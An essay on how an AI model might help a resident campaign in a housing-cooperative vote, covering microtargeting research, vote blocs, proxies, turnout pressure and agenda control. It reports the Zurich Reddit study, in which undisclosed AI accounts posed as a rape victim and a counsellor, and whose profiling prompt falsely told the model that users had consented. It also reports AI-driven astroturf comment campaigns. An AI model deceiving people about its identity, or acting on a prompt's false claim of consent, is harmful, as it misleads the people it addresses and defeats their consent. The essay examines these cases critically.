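Some of the disagreement comes from sample size. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect a difference of two points. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.43 points equally well would take about 40,000 people instead of 1,862. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) had only 33 participants. Its AI was more persuasive than written human arguments when it combined personal data with invented statistics, so the study doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

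Demographic facts are also a poor guide to what people think. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* suggests that the best argument may depend more on the issue than on the audience, and that GPT-4 may be wrong about what members of a given group believe. Giving a model Stefan's age and ethnicity would not have revealed anything about his hip. Better information does not necessarily solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models they tested in 2025 people's own written explanations of their views, and no method of personalising gained more than a point. This may be because people reveal their concerns in conversation anyway, which soon gives a model without a profile similar information.

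In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, messages personalised for the wrong sort of person raised less money than generic ones. The researchers think recipients found a mismatched appeal even less relevant than a neutral one. If Ayesha is worried about the service charge and gets a note about safe places to play, she may conclude that the resident sees her only as a mother.

Tailoring also has less to add when general arguments already work on most people. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to supply information, and it was clearly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. Of 14 characteristics they tested, only two reliably changed the size of that lead: how far people already agreed and how much they knew about the issue. This finding is about the AI's lead over people, not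 the effect of tailoring, but it suggests that a neighbour's remarks about the car park are a better guide for tailoring a message than their age or politics.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of tailoring helps, and by how much, than whether personalisation works, because a persuader who can tailor a message can also choose not to. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept that their failure to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it. The evidence is also thin, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study in its review that explicitly tested personalisation.

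### What a small gain is worth

If a gain of 0.43 points makes each of the other 40 voters 0.43 percentage points more likely to choose the garden, profiling all of them would add about a sixth of a vote. Under the coin-flip assumption, the garden's chance of winning would rise from 56% to about 58%, while the letter just before voting raised it to 82%.

The file could also be discovered. If that would lose the garden three votes, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain once the chance of discovery is above about 6%. That is a low threshold in a building with shared printers, group chats and a treasurer who gossips. The assistant can point out that this gives the resident a selfish reason to drop the idea.

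Profiling can still do harm when its average effect is small. A message that shifts one neighbour in ten by four points and has no effect on the rest averages 0.4 points, and that one neighbour may have been easy to move because of grief or debt. None of these experiments tested what people learn about each other by living next door for years. Researchers would also struggle to get permission to test how effective it is to frighten a mother about her son's health.

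The low average therefore weakens the practical case for profiling much more than the ethical case against it, because using Ruth's dread of conflict against her would be wrong whether or not it worked.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested profiling on people who hadn't agreed to it in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that sets its own rules and has almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies in the forum from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members.

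Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. Generic replies drew only on the post. For personalised replies, one model first estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies and a model chose the best by knockout tournament. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and kept the 478 that were not later deleted.

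Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies in the community's style 9.0%, and human comments 2.7%. With about 160 posts in each group, personalised replies earned about two more deltas than generic ones, a difference well within chance. The comparison with humans is also hard to interpret, because the AI sent the best of 16 drafts and some of its replies relied on invented life stories, while the human figure includes any direct reply, however hasty.

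Those stories caused much of the anger. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the post in which the forum's moderators told members what had happened. AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They also objected that the researchers had compiled personal data on people without their consent. Their other objection was that the ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, and the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

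The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Critics thought the harm went beyond the people who received replies. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members can't trust that they are talking to people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's comments, notes that research ethics focuses on individual consent and may overlook harm to a community's shared norms. A cooperative could suffer the same loss of trust, and its members can't simply move to another forum.

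The university first gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Before the study, its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

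404 Media also printed the instructions for the profiling model, which said that the users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. In fact, the users had not been told. A resident could likewise type "the neighbours are fine with this", and an assistant has no way to check. It should give such a claim little weight when the request is for a file of personal information about them. If the neighbours are fine with it, the resident can ask them for the information directly.

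### Is tailoring just good manners?

An objector could say that this argument would also rule out what good neighbours do, which is notice what matters to people and talk about it. Gutmann and Thompson's standard for deliberation is that people owe each other reasons the others can understand, and that is hard to meet without some idea of who the others are. A circular that ignores Stefan's hip shows him less respect than a note that takes it seriously. If an assistant could write only for a general audience, it couldn't help the resident answer Colin's question, and members would get more leaflets and less conversation.

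The objection succeeds against a ban on all tailoring. It also has some experimental support, because listening seems to persuade about as well as arguing. In one of the conditions that Argyle and colleagues tested, GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own. It asked people about their experience and encouraged them to find their own reasons to change position, a technique called motivational interviewing. This changed attitudes about as much as direct argument did. (Questions can also steer someone who doesn't realise where they lead, so the resident should say at the start which side they are on.)

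But the objection doesn't justify every use of personal knowledge. Knowing what Colin asked helps the resident choose a reason that he can weigh and reject, while knowing that Ruth hates rows supplies no reason, because her discomfort has no bearing on whether the building needs parking. The assistant can ask whether a message would still work if the resident explained why they had chosen it. A message to Colin would work just as well if it said "I'm writing about drainage because you asked", but telling Ruth "I'm writing every evening because I know you can't stand it" would end the conversation and possibly the friendship.

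Tailored messages can contradict each other even when each one gives a real reason. Suppose the resident promises Stefan an accessible parking space in the garden and promises Ayesha that no car will ever come through the gate. Each promise addresses something the neighbour cares about, but the resident can't keep both, and neither neighbour can see the other's note. The assistant should compare the messages and write only promises that the resident could pin up together on the noticeboard.

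Maureen is a harder case, because people are often most easily hurt through what they care about most. The roses are a reason for her to keep the garden and a reminder of her husband's death. If she has asked at a meeting what would happen to them, the resident should answer. If she has said nothing about them, and the resident wants to write that "Frank would have been heartbroken", the assistant should decline to write it. Maureen can't check what Frank would have thought, and the sentence works by making her feel that a vote for parking betrays him.

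Now suppose Maureen has said nothing, and the resident only wants her to know that the plan would remove the roses. The resident picked this fact because of her loss, which counts against sending it. But it is true and relevant, and she might be upset to learn it from the contractor. Keeping it from her because she is grieving would mean deciding for her what she can cope with. The assistant should help write a short note, to be sent early enough for her to think it over: "I wasn't sure whether you'd seen that the plan takes out the rose bed. The contractor says the roses could be moved in the autumn." The second sentence weakens the resident's case, but leaving it out would be unfair. Some people would still find the note intrusive, and a resident who knows Maureen well may be right not to send it.

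### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and in a very similar form in the UK, gives extra protection to data about health and data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, among other things. Anyone the law covers needs a specific ground for using such data, such as explicit consent or the person having plainly made the information public. The regulation doesn't define "political opinions", so a view about a car park may not qualify. Information about Stefan's hip is health data, however, and a union branch's membership list is also protected.

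The GDPR exempts what an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". That covers an address book, and probably a few private notes about how neighbours might vote, but the exemption is narrower than it sounds. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland kept as a memory aid about people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The court reasoned that the preaching reached beyond the preachers' own private lives. A court might treat a campaign inside one building differently, because it is closer to the resident's private life than preaching to strangers is. The resident's claim to the exemption would be weaker if five supporters shared the file.

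The exemption doesn't cover the cooperative, which holds payment records to collect the service charge and can't give them to one side of a campaign. It also doesn't cover the company that runs the assistant. The assistant shouldn't use the law to frighten a resident out of keeping ordinary notes, but it should mention the law if the notes include information about someone's health or if the resident plans to share them. If the GDPR applies, the people in the file generally have a right to see what it contains about them, so Maureen could ask to read her own entry.

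## Counting votes, forming blocs and mobilising supporters

The resident also wants to know how each member is likely to vote. Campaigners count likely votes to decide whom to talk to and whether they need a compromise. An assistant should help with a count based on what members have said, and it can help most by encouraging the resident to doubt the total.

Suppose 17 of the 41 voters have said they will vote for the garden, 14 have said parking, and ten haven't said. The garden needs four of those ten. If each is a coin flip, it has an 83% chance of winning. But people on a doorstep often say what the caller wants to hear. If two of the 17 were only being polite and will vote for parking, the garden needs six of the ten, and its chance falls to 38%. The assistant should show the resident both figures.

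An assistant should help count likely votes only until a secret ballot begins. California requires homeowners' associations to hold secret ballots on several matters, including giving someone exclusive use of a common area, which might apply to assigning 18 parking spaces in a former garden. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1184* (2026), an analysis of a bill on these associations, explains that secrecy lets members vote their conscience. An assistant should therefore refuse to help the resident find out how people actually voted, for instance by asking supporters to photograph their ballot papers.

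### What a bloc of three gains on a board of nine

The effect of a bloc is easiest to calculate on the nine-member board, where five votes win. The calculation again assumes that each member is equally likely to favour either side.

A member who votes alone then decides the outcome 27% of the time, because the other eight split evenly in 70 of the 256 ways they can vote.

Now suppose three members always vote together. The other six can vote in 64 ways. The bloc decides the result when two, three or four of the six vote yes, which happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 cases, or 78%. If fewer vote yes, the motion fails even with the bloc's support, and if more do, it passes without the bloc.

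An outsider still needs the other eight votes to split evenly. This happens if the bloc and exactly one of the other five outsiders vote yes, or if the bloc votes no and exactly four of those five vote yes. Each can happen in five ways, which makes ten cases out of 64, or 16%.

The bloc has a 78% chance of deciding the vote, but each member's own chance depends on how the three choose the bloc's position. If one member chooses it alone, that member has a 78% chance and the other two have none. If they choose by internal majority, each member decides the position when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so each has a 39% chance.

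Members get the result they want whenever their vote is decisive, and half the time otherwise. On a board without blocs, each member therefore gets their way 64% of the time. If there is one bloc that votes internally, its members get their way 70% of the time and outsiders get theirs 58% of the time.

The advantage lasts only until somebody else copies the tactic. The table shows each member's chance of being decisive when every bloc has three members and decides how to vote by majority.

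| Board | First three members | Next three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| One bloc | 39% | 16% | 16% |
| Two blocs | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Three blocs | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Outsiders who form a second bloc raise their chance of casting the deciding vote from 16% to 25%, but everyone then has slightly less influence than when they all voted alone.

The coin-flip assumption exaggerates what a promise adds when members are already like-minded. Three members who agree about everything would vote together anyway.

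### Whether outsiders have a complaint

In one sense, the six outsiders have lost nothing they were entitled to. Their influence would fall in the same way if three colleagues happened to persuade each other over dinner. They are free to form their own bloc, and getting their way 58% of the time instead of 64% is a modest drop. People form trade unions and political parties because they get more done by acting together, and members who rent the smallest flats may have no other way to match the influence of a well-connected chair.

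The better complaint is that if the three promise their votes before the meeting, the outsiders are arguing with people who have agreed not to change their minds. The board can also end up doing what most of its members oppose. Suppose two of the three and two outsiders favour a motion. The bloc votes yes as a unit, so the motion passes five to four, although five of the nine members were against it. If we include cases where the bloc defeats a motion the majority wanted, the board goes against its majority about 18% of the time.

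The outsiders' loss of influence is therefore ordinary politics, but they can reasonably object to a bloc that hides its existence or whose members can't change their minds when given good reasons. An assistant can help members write an agreement that they are willing to announce, that ends with this vote, and that lets anyone leave after hearing the discussion. It should not help enforce the agreement with threats, such as a hint that the managing agent might hear about a member's unauthorised lodger.

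### Trading votes

In a vote trade, members support something they would otherwise oppose in return for votes on something they care about more. Suppose three board members live on the ground floor and want a ramp, three live on the top floor and want a better lift, and three live in between. Each project is worth £500 to each of its three supporters and costs each of the other six £100. Without a trade, each project loses by six votes to three. If the ground-floor and top-floor members trade votes, both projects pass. Each trader gains £400, each member in the middle loses £200, and the nine together are £1,800 better off.

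Now suppose each project costs the other six members £300 each. The traders still gain £200 each, so they have a reason to trade, but the middle-floor members lose £600 each and the board as a whole is £600 worse off. If the middle-floor members then trade votes for a project of their own on the same terms, all three projects pass, and every member gains £500 but loses £600. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described this result in 1973 as the paradox of vote trading.

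An assistant asked to arrange a trade should therefore work out who would lose out from it. If the resident offers to support a neighbour's bike shed in return for a vote for the garden, the assistant can help word the offer and suggest that both of them mention it at the meeting, where anyone who would lose out can object. It should decline to help buy votes with money. Trading votes can be illegal for public officials. California's Penal Code makes it a crime for a city council member to trade an official vote for another member's, so an assistant should check whether a trade would be legal for a councillor before drafting anything.

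### Carrying other people's votes

A proxy is a written authority for someone else to cast a member's vote. Members who are ill, abroad or unable to manage the stairs to the meeting room can use one to take part. A campaigner who collects many proxies can cast a bloc of votes.

Suppose five of the 41 voters give the resident proxies without instructions. The resident then casts six votes, which decide the outcome 69% of the time on the coin-flip assumption, compared with 12.5% for a single vote. If the five voters instead state on their proxy forms whether they are for or against the car park, the resident only delivers their decisions and gains no extra influence.

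The assistant should first check whether the cooperative's rulebook allows proxies and whether it limits how many one person may hold. It can then draft a form with boxes for "for", "against" and "use your judgement", a line explaining how to withdraw the proxy, and the chair's name as an alternative holder. It should advise against collecting signed blank forms from neighbours who haven't seen the proposal, because they would be giving away their vote without knowing there is a decision to make.

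### Getting people to vote

Nineteen of the 60 households are not expected to vote. Each extra supporter who votes improves the garden's margin by one vote, half as much as converting an opponent would. Two extra supporters would raise the garden's chance of winning from 56% to 68%.

Simple reminders can raise turnout slightly in public elections. Allison Dale and Aaron Strauss reported in 2009 that text messages raised it by about three percentage points among people who had recently registered. In an experiment during the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask people when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout rose by 4.1 points among those reached, while a standard encouraging call had no clear effect. The gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, perhaps because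 larger households already make such plans together.

Shame is more effective at getting people to vote. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer ran an experiment with about 180,000 Michigan households before the August 2006 primary. They sent some households one of four letters and the rest nothing.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
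| Voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| Researchers are studying who votes | 32.2% |
| Shows whether people in this household voted before | 34.5% |
| Also shows whether the neighbours voted, and promises an updated chart | 37.8% |

The letter with a chart of neighbours' voting records raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, four and a half times as much as the letter appealing to duty. The chart was accurate, Michigan's records of who votes are public, and the letter was open about its method. A rule against deception would therefore not stop an assistant from writing a similar letter.

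In a cooperative, however, the people on the chart are neighbours who use the same staircase. Ayesha, who never comes to meetings, would be near the top of any list of absentees, and every morning she would meet people who had read it. A household may also stay away because of illness, a bereavement or a dispute with the board that it doesn't want to discuss, and a chart would put pressure on it to explain. If the effect were as large as in Michigan, sending a chart to all 19 households would add about one and a half voters, and some of the extra votes would be for parking.

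The assistant should decline to make the chart or to write a message threatening to publish one. It can suggest that the resident ask people what would make it easier to take part, then help arrange a lift, a proxy or someone to mind Ayesha's boys during the meeting. The resident shouldn't make the offer of childcare depend on how Ayesha votes.

### One author behind many letters

Campaigns have long written messages for supporters to send under their own names. Using a form letter is honest in one respect, because a board that receives five identical emails can see that they have a common source. An assistant can now reword the letter in five voices, each with a different opening complaint, so that readers no longer notice the common source.

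Five independent complaints are stronger evidence than one complaint sent under five names. Suppose a household is twice as likely to complain about a scheme if the scheme is bad, and a board member starts out thinking that good and bad are equally likely. Each independent complaint doubles the odds that the scheme is bad, so five raise them to 32 to one, and the member should be 97% confident that it is bad. One complaint sent under five names raises the odds only to two to one, or 67%. Five neighbours who willingly sign the same text provide more evidence than one who complains alone, but less than five who each decided to write.

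The assistant should offer supporters a shared text that names the garden group, or ask each of them why they care and help them write about their reasons. It should decline to disguise a shared text as independent letters and never write on behalf of a neighbour who hasn't agreed. Developers' rules on deceptive campaigns already prohibit inventing supporters.

### What happened at the air regulator

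In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down sales of gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished in Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had used the platform to run the campaign.

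Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied, of whom two had sent their comments and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found several messages that appeared to come from different people but were sent from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written.

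These facts justify an investigation, but they don't establish that the comments were mostly fake or that AI wrote them. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, with three unauthorised comments out of five the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine replies would be a response rate of about 4%. Its chief executive later told Takemura the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it does sell AI tools for personalising messages.

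The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, and agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but that was in a sponsored article. The board may also have been influenced by a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge the rules in court, and by worries about costs among many of the about 250 people who joined the meeting.

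Similar complaints came from elsewhere. Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails through another platform, Speak4, and at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had campaigned for the Southern California rules. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline and found that the constituents had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

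Faking public support doesn't require AI. According to *AB 1736*, the California Legislature's analysis of a bill on lobbying, the US telecoms regulator received 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and investigators found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI mainly makes it easier to word each fake comment differently. Far fewer would be needed to mislead the board of a housing cooperative, which usually hears from two people about an agenda item and might mistake five emails for widespread opposition.

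### Real neighbours and a hidden sponsor

A newer case in Tennessee involved real residents. In July 2026, Ashley Smith received a text from a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities, asking her to support Flock's licence-plate cameras in Knox County. The group offered to have AI draft an email to officials. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that Smith noticed the group would supply the draft only if she said she supported the cameras. She wrote to the officials herself to complain about the campaign.

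Offering a draft only to supporters is ordinary campaigning, and the garden group would do the same. The problem was that the text revealed little about who was behind it. A new non-profit ran the campaign in what Sledge describes as a partnership with Flock, though the non-profit's website says it designed and ran the campaign independently. Either way, a resident deciding whether to lend her name would want to know that the company selling the cameras was involved. The campaign failed when the county commission voted in August to cancel the contract. Smith's account suggests that the concealment made at least one resident trust the company less.

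If a paving contractor paid for the parking group's leaflets, the assistant should include that fact in the leaflets or decline to write them. The same goes for a resident who has promised to sell the contractor a strip of land.

### Wikipedia's rule on canvassing

Wikipedia's volunteer editors settle disputes mostly by discussion, and any reader can join in. Someone who invites 20 like-minded friends can therefore change the apparent consensus without adding an argument. Under the site's guideline on canvassing, whether an invitation is acceptable depends on how many people receive it, whether its wording is neutral, whether the sender chose recipients for their opinions, and whether it is public. Editors call choosing recipients for their opinions "vote-stacking" and inviting people by private email "stealth canvassing". In 2009, Wikipedia's arbitration committee sanctioned editors who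 had coordinated their work on Eastern European articles through a secret mailing list.

Some of this would be too strict for a ballot, where the electorate is fixed and each side expects the other to mobilise its supporters.

| Message | Open discussion, as on Wikipedia | Ballot of 60 households |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral notice to everyone | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "Save the garden" to everyone | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
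| "Please vote" to known supporters only | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| Private plan to appear unconnected | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

A thinly attended meeting that votes by show of hands falls between the two. If 15 people normally come and the resident quietly brings eight friends, the others may not realise that anything important is being decided until the vote. When the resident asks for messages to those eight, the assistant should write them and also suggest a plain notice to all 60 households with the date, the proposal and the papers.

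### When board members may not coordinate in private

Members of a public body have less freedom than residents to organise votes in private. Under the current text of California's open-meeting law for local government, the *Ralph M. Brown Act* (California Legislature, 2026), a majority of a council or similar body may not use "a series of communications of any kind, directly or through intermediaries" to discuss or decide its business outside an authorised meeting. On a board of nine, three members who privately agree to vote together don't break this rule by themselves. If they sound out two more, they form a majority and break it, even if each conversation involves only two people.

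Members can break the law without reaching agreement. A court suggested in 2006 that private conversations were unlawful only if they produced a collective decision. Crafton Hills College (2015), in guidance on teleconferences, explains that lawmakers rejected this reading in 2008, so the ban also covers working towards a decision. The Act also prevents a member from responding directly to a colleague's social media post about the body's business, and counts reaction icons as communication.

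This makes counting votes riskier than it looks. A resident may lobby each member of a city council separately, but a resident who tells the sixth member what the first five think could become an intermediary through whom a majority deliberates. The Act lets council staff answer members' questions one at a time only if the staff don't pass on other members' positions. An assistant helping with a campaign aimed at a public board should keep to the same limit and leave statements like "four of your colleagues are with us" out of its letters.

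The Brown Act usually doesn't apply to private associations. California bars their boards from acting outside meetings and from holding meetings by email except in emergencies. But according to the law firm Adams Stirling, a court held that directors who discuss business by email beforehand are not holding a "board meeting". A bill would close most of this gap by banning a majority of directors from using a series of communications to deliberate privately. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1184* (2026), directors could still send messages that only schedule or organise a meeting and contain no advocacy. At the end of August 2026, the Assembly still had to agree to the Senate's amendments to the bill.

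Such rules may not suit a board of volunteers. Volunteers may have to talk between monthly meetings to get anything done, and banning this could leave the chair or a paid manager as the only person who knows everyone's opinion. The law and rulebook that apply to the invented cooperative may differ, so the assistant should ask which rules apply before helping directors agree on a position. If no rule forbids this, the directors can still tell the members what they discussed.

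Officials may also ask for help describing what they have already done. Transformer reports that Lee Spell, the Georgia city manager, asked ChatGPT to "reword this [email] without sound like we broke the law". If an assistant gets such a request about a private board discussion, it should ask what happened. If the directors broke a rule, they may need to discuss the matter again in an open meeting, and better wording would only make the breach harder for members to see.

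### When an agent sends the messages

So far, the assistant has drafted messages and the resident has sent them. An agent connected to the resident's email and the residents' group chat can also send messages, read the replies and follow up. The resident may not see each message before a neighbour does, so a mistaken figure can reach 59 households in a minute.

California has begun to limit the use of AI in government proceedings. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the text of a law the governor signed on 30 September. Under the law, an AI system does not count as a "member of the public" for the purposes of the Brown Act and several other statutes, and nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person took part in a government proceeding. People may still use AI or agents for their own participation, provided its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation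 by a natural person".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) notes that AI can be especially valuable to people who face barriers to taking part, such as those with disabilities. Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would obstruct participation and do little about fraud. The committee then proposed the exception for people's own use. The committee also describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object, then writes letters and speeches. Even if each objection comes from a real, well-informed neighbour, together they could overwhelm a planning office.

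The law doesn't apply to a private cooperative, but the number of messages a person would ordinarily send is a sensible limit there too. One resident could plausibly send everyone a letter, a reminder and a correction. If ten residents' agents each did the same, every household would get 30 messages, and most people would stop reading them. An agent should count the messages each household has already received from others, if it can see that, and suggest a joint notice.

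Follow-up messages need a firmer limit. An agent told to reach 21 votes has a reason to write to Ruth again every evening, and it lacks the embarrassment that might stop a person. It should send only the reminders the resident has approved, and none to anyone who has said no or asked it to stop. Even if the resident's instructions say to keep writing to those people, it should stop and tell the resident.

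An agent that writes to neighbours also has to be honest about what it is. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote in an election, though it is unclear whether a residents' ballot counts. A message might begin, "I'm an AI assistant writing for the garden group. The organisers can read your reply." Without the second sentence, a neighbour might take the agent for a harmless scheduling tool and confide something about their health or money, which would end up in the resident's notes.

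Before sending anything, the agent should show the resident the full text, the list of recipients and the reason for leaving anyone out. It should get separate approval for any later message that makes a new claim or goes to new people, and pass any real arguments in the replies back to the resident. If Colin replies that the drainage figure looks wrong, he should hear from a neighbour who has checked it. An agent that contacts members of a public board could easily carry each member's answer to the next, so it should keep those conversations separate and never report a running total to the board.

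## Using the agenda and the rules of procedure

Last, the resident asks for a plan for the agenda. Agenda control, as political scientists call influence over the timing, options and order of votes, can win a vote without changing anybody's mind. But rules of procedure also protect members who have little influence, so an assistant shouldn't treat every question about procedure as an attempt to manipulate the vote.

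### Three options and no stable winner

Suppose some parents propose a third use for the land, a fenced playground with a rubber surface. This time all 60 households will vote, and they fall into three equal groups.

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Garden | Parking | Playground |
| 20 | Parking | Playground | Garden |
| 20 | Playground | Garden | Parking |

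If members compare two options at a time, the garden beats parking, parking beats the playground, and the playground beats the garden, each by 40 votes to 20. These results form a cycle, so whichever option the cooperative adopts, 40 households would have preferred the same alternative.

Many meetings vote on two options, drop the loser and put the winner against the next. If the first vote is between parking and the playground, parking wins and then loses to the garden. If the first vote is between the garden and parking, the garden wins and then loses to the playground. As long as everyone votes for the option they like better, whichever of the three enters last wins. The resident therefore only has to persuade the chair to leave the garden until the end, and can give a reason that sounds sensible: "let's settle on the best alternative before we compare it with what we have."

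The order can matter even without a cycle. Some meetings take the options one by one and adopt the first to get a majority. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues point out in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) that under this method, an option that would beat every rival is certain to win only if it comes up last or second to last. Suppose the second and third groups both rank the garden second, so that it would beat either rival 40–20. If the chair begins with "Shall we keep the garden?", 40 households vote no because each hopes its own favourite will win. Parking then beats the playground 40–20.

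### Members who think ahead

In the original cycle, the parking supporters can defeat the resident's plan if they anticipate it. When parking faces the playground, they vote for the playground, which wins and then beats the garden, giving them their second choice instead of their third. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, describes this kind of strategic voting as a counter to agenda-setting. If the resident expects it, they can leave parking until last, because the playground's supporters will then back the garden in the first round to keep parking out.

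According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, committees often use agendas that give the setter more influence, even over strategic voters, than the one type of agenda that much of the theory assumes. That theory holds that strategic voters considerably reduce an agenda-setter's power.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) examines a chair who can make a new proposal after each vote. Suppose there are two votes, and the playground goes ahead if nothing else passes. Only the chair, who belongs to the first group, may make proposals. If the first proposal fails, the chair will propose parking, which will beat the playground. So the chair proposes the garden first. The 20 households that most want the playground vote for the garden because they would otherwise get parking. The garden passes 40–20, even though 40 households prefer the playground to the garden and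 can all see what the chair is doing.

The chair loses this power if other members can make proposals too. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, suggests equal access to the agenda as a general remedy for agenda control.

### The flying club

In the 1970s the law professor Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had narrowed the options to a few hundred fleets, but members still disagreed strongly, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how Levine and Plott, who had an opportunity to shape the agenda, designed it to steer the club towards the fleet they wanted, which the club then chose.

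A meeting can't vote on hundreds of fleets two at a time, so an agenda has to divide them with a series of questions, where each answer rules out many fleets at once. A cooperative does the same when it asks "How many parking spaces should we have?" before it asks whether members want any.

One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so Levine and Plott also ran laboratory experiments in which committees eliminated options in sequence. The agenda strongly influenced the final choice, but members could hardly talk to each other, and some theories predicted that the agenda would matter less with more discussion. Cohen, Levine and Plott tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) with a design that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor. They had not established how widely this result holds.

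Levine and Plott had a partial defence. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, they note that probably no method short of dictatorship reliably turns members' preferences into a consistent choice. Somebody has to pick an order, and there may be no neutral one. But that doesn't justify picking it for private reasons. Members could have proposed another order or voted strategically if they had learned before the meeting, rather than from a journal afterwards, that the agenda's designers had a favourite fleet.

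### Riker and his critics

William Riker made such tactics central to his account of politics and coined the term "heresthetic" for them. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, lists the three forms Riker identified: controlling the procedure, voting strategically, and introducing a new issue or option that splits the existing majority. Riker suggested that the third might be the most common.

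*Strategic voting and agenda control* (Mackie, 2003) shows how a 40% minority could win by adding a third option. Suppose 36 households prefer parking to a garden and 24 prefer the garden. The garden's supporters propose a playground, which divides the majority.

| Households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Garden | Playground | Parking |
| 18 | Parking | Garden | Playground |
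| 18 | Playground | Parking | Garden |

The playground beats parking 42–18, and the garden then beats the playground 42–18. The garden wins although 36 households prefer parking to it. The trick works only if something stops those households from demanding a final vote between parking and the garden, which parking would win.

Riker concluded that votes can't reveal the will of the people, because nobody can tell a manipulated result from an honest one. He thought elections were useful for removing bad officials. Mackie, his most thorough critic, replies that although manipulation might go unnoticed in any single vote, it doesn't follow that it would go unnoticed in all of them. Mackie also re-examined the dozen or so alleged cases of manipulation that Riker's school had collected from nearly 3,000 years of politics, and argues that in each, either the manipulation didn't happen or the evidence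 for it is very weak. Dowding considers this the best part of Mackie's book.

Data on real votes mostly support the critics. Bredereck and colleagues found in experiments with such data that changing the agenda could rarely make a chosen option win. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 99.6% of 538 American ranked-choice elections had a candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head, which rules out a cycle at the top.

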